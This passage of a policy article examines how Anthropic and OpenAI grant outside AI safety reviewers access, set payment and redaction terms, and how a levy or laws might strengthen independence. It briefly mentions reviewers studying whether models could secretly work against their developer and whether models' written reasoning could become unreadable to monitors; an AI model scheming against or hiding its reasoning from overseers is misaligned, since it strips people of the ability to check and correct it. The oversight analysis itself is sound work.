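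The two accounts could be partly compatible, because a company might treat something an employee told METR as mishandled information while the employee thought sharing it was part of the job. OpenAI has not published its evidence, so outsiders can't tell who is right. Either way, other employees may become more guarded, because an engineer who doesn't know which conversation led to Korbak losing his job has a good reason to tell the next reviewer as little as possible.

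A reviewer who refuses payment does not protect the developer's employees, who are the ones at risk. OpenAI could have prevented some of their fear by giving them a written list of what they may tell METR and confirming that nobody would lose their job for staying within it.

### Anthropic's three levels of access

In mid-October Reuters reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish, because they feared that reports would reveal trade secrets. Dario Amodei had publicly argued that evaluators should publish their main findings without editorial control, so his company's negotiators seem to have started from a more cautious position than his. A source told Reuters that Anthropic had since become more flexible.

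On 15 October Anthropic announced its terms. The six METR employees have company laptops, office space and access close to that of Anthropic's own risk assessors. They can't see customer data, legally privileged information or the design of the models. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings about risks, incidents or company practices, but it can require redactions in narrowly defined categories. METR can publicly dispute a redaction without revealing the redacted information.

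Anthropic has divided its evaluators into three tiers:

| Tier | Access | Right to publish | Known members |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest | Narrow investigations | Only with Anthropic's approval | SecureBio |
| Middle | More information | No approval needed; evaluators can dispute redactions publicly | None named |
| Highest | Close to an employee's | Similar to the middle tier | METR |

SecureBio is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. SecureBio's principles forbid developers from removing results because they are unfavourable, but Anthropic must approve publication. These rules are compatible only if Anthropic uses its approval to protect confidential information. Anthropic has said it will consider giving SecureBio more freedom after the review.

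Payment also varies among reviewers. METR takes no payment. Anthropic is directly paying Accenture staff from Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, to test safeguards and assess whether models behave as intended, according to CNBC (2026). It is unclear whether Anthropic pays SecureBio, which charges for some reviews and not others. Anthropic has said that METR and other nonprofits plan to use their own funds for the pilot, and SecureBio may be one of those nonprofits.

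Anthropic's principle that evaluators should not depend on it financially or operationally is hard to apply here. Faculty earns money from Anthropic, although losing that income would barely affect Faculty's parent company. METR needs Anthropic's laptops and internal systems to do its work. That dependence may be unavoidable, since inspecting a company's systems requires access to them, but it gives Anthropic power over METR that it doesn't have over a reviewer who uses only public information.

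Anthropic has also encouraged its employees to share information with METR as they would with colleagues who study AI risk, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. This may matter as much as the laptops, because staff often know which documents are worth reading. METR had asked developers to allow private interviews with staff, publish assessments promptly and be open about limits on access. NDTV reports that METR has promised to describe the limits on its own work at Anthropic.

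Anthropic compares the arrangement to bank supervision, in which regulators keep examiners permanently inside the largest banks. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, the security consultant Jacob Krell objects that big banks get whole teams of examiners and that "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab". John Strand, who owns a security firm, called the arrangement the best news he had seen all week and hoped other developers would copy it. Krell is probably right that six people will miss a lot, but the bigger weakness in the comparison is that Anthropic can end its reviewers' access, while a bank can't make its examiners leave.

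The ban on seeing model designs could also hide changes that matter for safety. Reviewers now learn a great deal by reading the reasoning that models write out before they act. If a developer changed a model's design so that it did more of this reasoning in a form people can't read, the change would be both a trade secret and a serious safety concern. METR might notice that the transcripts had become less informative, but it couldn't inspect the design to find out why.

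### OpenAI's four agreements

On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with four assessors. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes OpenAI's promise to give them access to model checkpoints (versions of a model saved at different stages of training), source code, training data, monitoring systems and staff, depending on what each assessment needs.

| Assessor | What it will examine | Limits |
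|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against OpenAI, and whether OpenAI would notice | Six people for four months; OpenAI picks which staff they interview |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training by reward | Narrower than METR's own proposal |
| Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks; no publishing results about internal-only models |
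| Goodfire | The inner workings of models during training | Mainly for OpenAI's researchers, though Goodfire will publish some findings |

Apollo's agreement gives it far more time than METR had after the Hugging Face attack. Six people working for four months can do about 500 days of work, while three people on site for six days could do at most 18. METR will also get to sample checkpoints from the training run and choose what to investigate in it, whereas in August it couldn't use the model responsible for most of the attack.

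Apollo will publish two reports. OpenAI can ask it to redact confidential information, even when that information is the evidence for a conclusion, but can't request a redaction simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how any redactions affect its conclusions. OpenAI's power is broader than Anthropic's power over METR, because "confidential" covers much more than a short list of forbidden subjects.

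Under an extra condition for interviews, Apollo can publish an employee's claim only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo finds independent evidence. For example, if an engineer says her team ignored a warning about a model, the evidence might be the warning in a log. If OpenAI refuses to confirm a claim, Apollo can report the refusal and how it limits the conclusions. The rule has some merit because employees can be mistaken, but it is likely to fail when the only evidence is what people remember. OpenAI also chooses whom Apollo interviews.

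Mother Jones reports that in many cases OpenAI also approves each member of the assessor's team. The magazine's parent company is suing OpenAI over copyright, so it isn't a neutral critic, but a power to reject individual reviewers is still serious. Security concerns would justify rejecting someone who might leak secrets, but not rejecting a researcher because she had criticised OpenAI, and outsiders may not be able to tell which reason was behind a rejection.

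It is unclear whether OpenAI pays Apollo, Transluce or Goodfire, though Apollo usually charges a market price. OpenAI has promised Apollo and Transluce the computing power they need for tests. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, a post by the blogger thezvi, relays a report by The Information that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. Goodfire's founders evidently weren't desperate for OpenAI's money, but an assessor that might later sell itself to the company it reviews is in a different position from METR.

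In September, Sam Altman promised to match Anthropic's pledge to give assessors nearly the access an employee has. Thezvi argues that these agreements fall well short of that promise because they are brief, restrict whom assessors can talk to and give no access to Slack, OpenAI's internal messaging system. None of the assessors will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules. The three researchers who were dismissed all saw the announcement as a retreat. Balesni said he had watched outside reviewers negotiate for small improvements in access during his last week at the company, and had asked colleagues why they were negotiating at all after Altman's promise.

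OpenAI calls these agreements a first phase. It says it designed the process with the assessors' advice to balance access against security and confidentiality, and that the industry has no standard terms yet. It plans a second, longer assessment by Transluce in early 2027 and may let METR do a broader study of its monitoring. Even thezvi praised the choice of assessors, and the policy advocate Nathan Calvin called the agreements reasonable if better ones follow, though OpenAI will decide whether they do.

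### An accord that leaves the choice to the company

OpenAI also says the agreements support its commitments under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page voluntary statement that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed on 29 September. According to CNBC, Trump used the accord to encourage companies to "partner with an independent external auditor or evaluator", and the text makes each company responsible for developing its own technology safely.

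This wording leaves the choice of auditor to the company. A company could invite METR, hire an accounting firm or pay a small start-up that depends on it for most of its income. It could also choose an auditor that asks for little access, provided it could call the auditor independent. Thezvi thinks OpenAI's agreements plausibly satisfy the accord even though they fall short of Altman's pledge, so the accord seems to require less than OpenAI had already promised.

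Trump called the accord "morally binding", but a company that ignored it would face no legal penalty. Andrew Freedman of Fathom told CNBC that without government oversight, evaluators that need AI companies' money could "start rubber-stamping stuff". Companies could put similar pressure on unpaid evaluators by controlling their access.

### The benchmark whose funder stayed secret

The dispute over FrontierMath shows how confidentiality can make a reviewer look less independent. Epoch AI published the benchmark, a set of very hard mathematics problems, in November 2024 without saying that OpenAI had paid for it. In December, OpenAI announced that its o3 model had scored about 25% on the benchmark, a record. The same day, Epoch acknowledged OpenAI's support in a new version of its paper.

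In January 2025 a LessWrong user complained that mathematicians who wrote the problems hadn't known about OpenAI's role. Tamay Besiroglu, a co-founder of Epoch, replied that Epoch's contract had barred it from naming OpenAI until around the launch of o3, and that Epoch should have negotiated harder. He also said that OpenAI could see most of the problems and solutions. OpenAI had promised verbally not to train its models on them, and Epoch was keeping some problems back to check the results itself.

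There is no proof that OpenAI cheated. But readers of the o3 announcement didn't know that OpenAI had paid for the test and had access to most of the answers, so they couldn't judge how far to trust the score.

Epoch AI now promises to disclose research sponsorship and data-access agreements with industry, and it prefers projects it can publish with full editorial independence. These changes are a good response to the scandal because they address the secrecy, not just the payment. Epoch has kept working for OpenAI, including on a 2026 audit of FrontierMath's data. Before METR began the Hugging Face investigation, it won the right to describe its terms, so its readers knew what OpenAI controlled.

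Epoch also invests some of its money in semiconductor and AI companies, which Anthropic's rule against owning shares in a reviewed company might forbid.

### What a levy could change

In all of these cases the developer invited the reviewer or agreed to let it in. The other powers varied:

| Case | Who paid | Who set the scope | Access and publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch's FrontierMath | OpenAI | OpenAI and Epoch, by contract | OpenAI could see most problems and delayed disclosure of its funding |
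| METR and Redwood after the Hugging Face attack | The reviewers, with free credits from OpenAI | OpenAI set the dates; both sides agreed the questions | OpenAI could redact almost anything non-public |
| METR at Anthropic | METR | METR, within the areas Anthropic opened | Anthropic could redact narrow categories but not veto findings |
| SecureBio at Anthropic | Unclear | Apparently Anthropic | Anthropic had to approve publication |
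| Apollo at OpenAI | Unclear | Both, by agreement | OpenAI chose interviewees and could redact confidential evidence |

A levy could replace the payments that Anthropic makes to Faculty and any that OpenAI makes to Apollo. It could also pay for larger teams and buy the model credits that METR now gets for free. If a fund chose the reviewers, a developer could no longer pick a friendly one. But Goodfire's help with training should probably stay outside the fund, since its main purpose is to serve OpenAI's own researchers.

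A fund would have limited influence over a review's scope. It could refuse to finance a review whose terms, like those of the Hugging Face agreement, excluded the adequacy of the developer's repairs. But this would matter only to a developer that needed the review. Others might be happy to avoid the trouble of being reviewed.

A fund with $50 million couldn't make OpenAI hand over an unreleased model, open its internal messages or let reviewers talk to an engineer in private. METR wants outside investigators of serious incidents to be able to run the models involved and study their training data, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. The investigators would need either the developer's consent or a law to get that access.

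Existing laws and codes only partly address this problem. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) explains that Illinois will require developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish summaries of their audits. Those audits will test compliance with the rules, so they may not cover everything a reviewer like METR would want to investigate. Developers that sign the EU's code of practice must give qualified outside evaluators adequate access, information and time. A regulator could define "adequate" as at least the twenty days that AEF-1 suggests for many evaluations, and longer for a company's internal systems.

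A law could also protect employees who answer an authorised reviewer's questions. It could require a company that fires one of them within a year to give a written reason, which an employment tribunal or court could examine. Korbak says he never received a written reason. Companies could still dismiss people who leak secrets to competitors, but they would have to show that the leak had happened.

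An opinion article in Financial Express proposes that disputes over publication go to an independent person with security expertise, who would decide what to leave out when publication could cause harm. The public report would still give the reviewer's conclusion and the reasons for any redactions. Companies could challenge factual errors, but they couldn't suppress a finding by arguing over its wording. Anthropic and METR could write such a referee into their contract now, without waiting for legislation.

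A contract can settle many of these questions while it lasts, and Anthropic has used one to give up its veto over METR's findings. But if Anthropic broke its promise, METR would have to decide whether to sue a company whose permission it needs for its next investigation.
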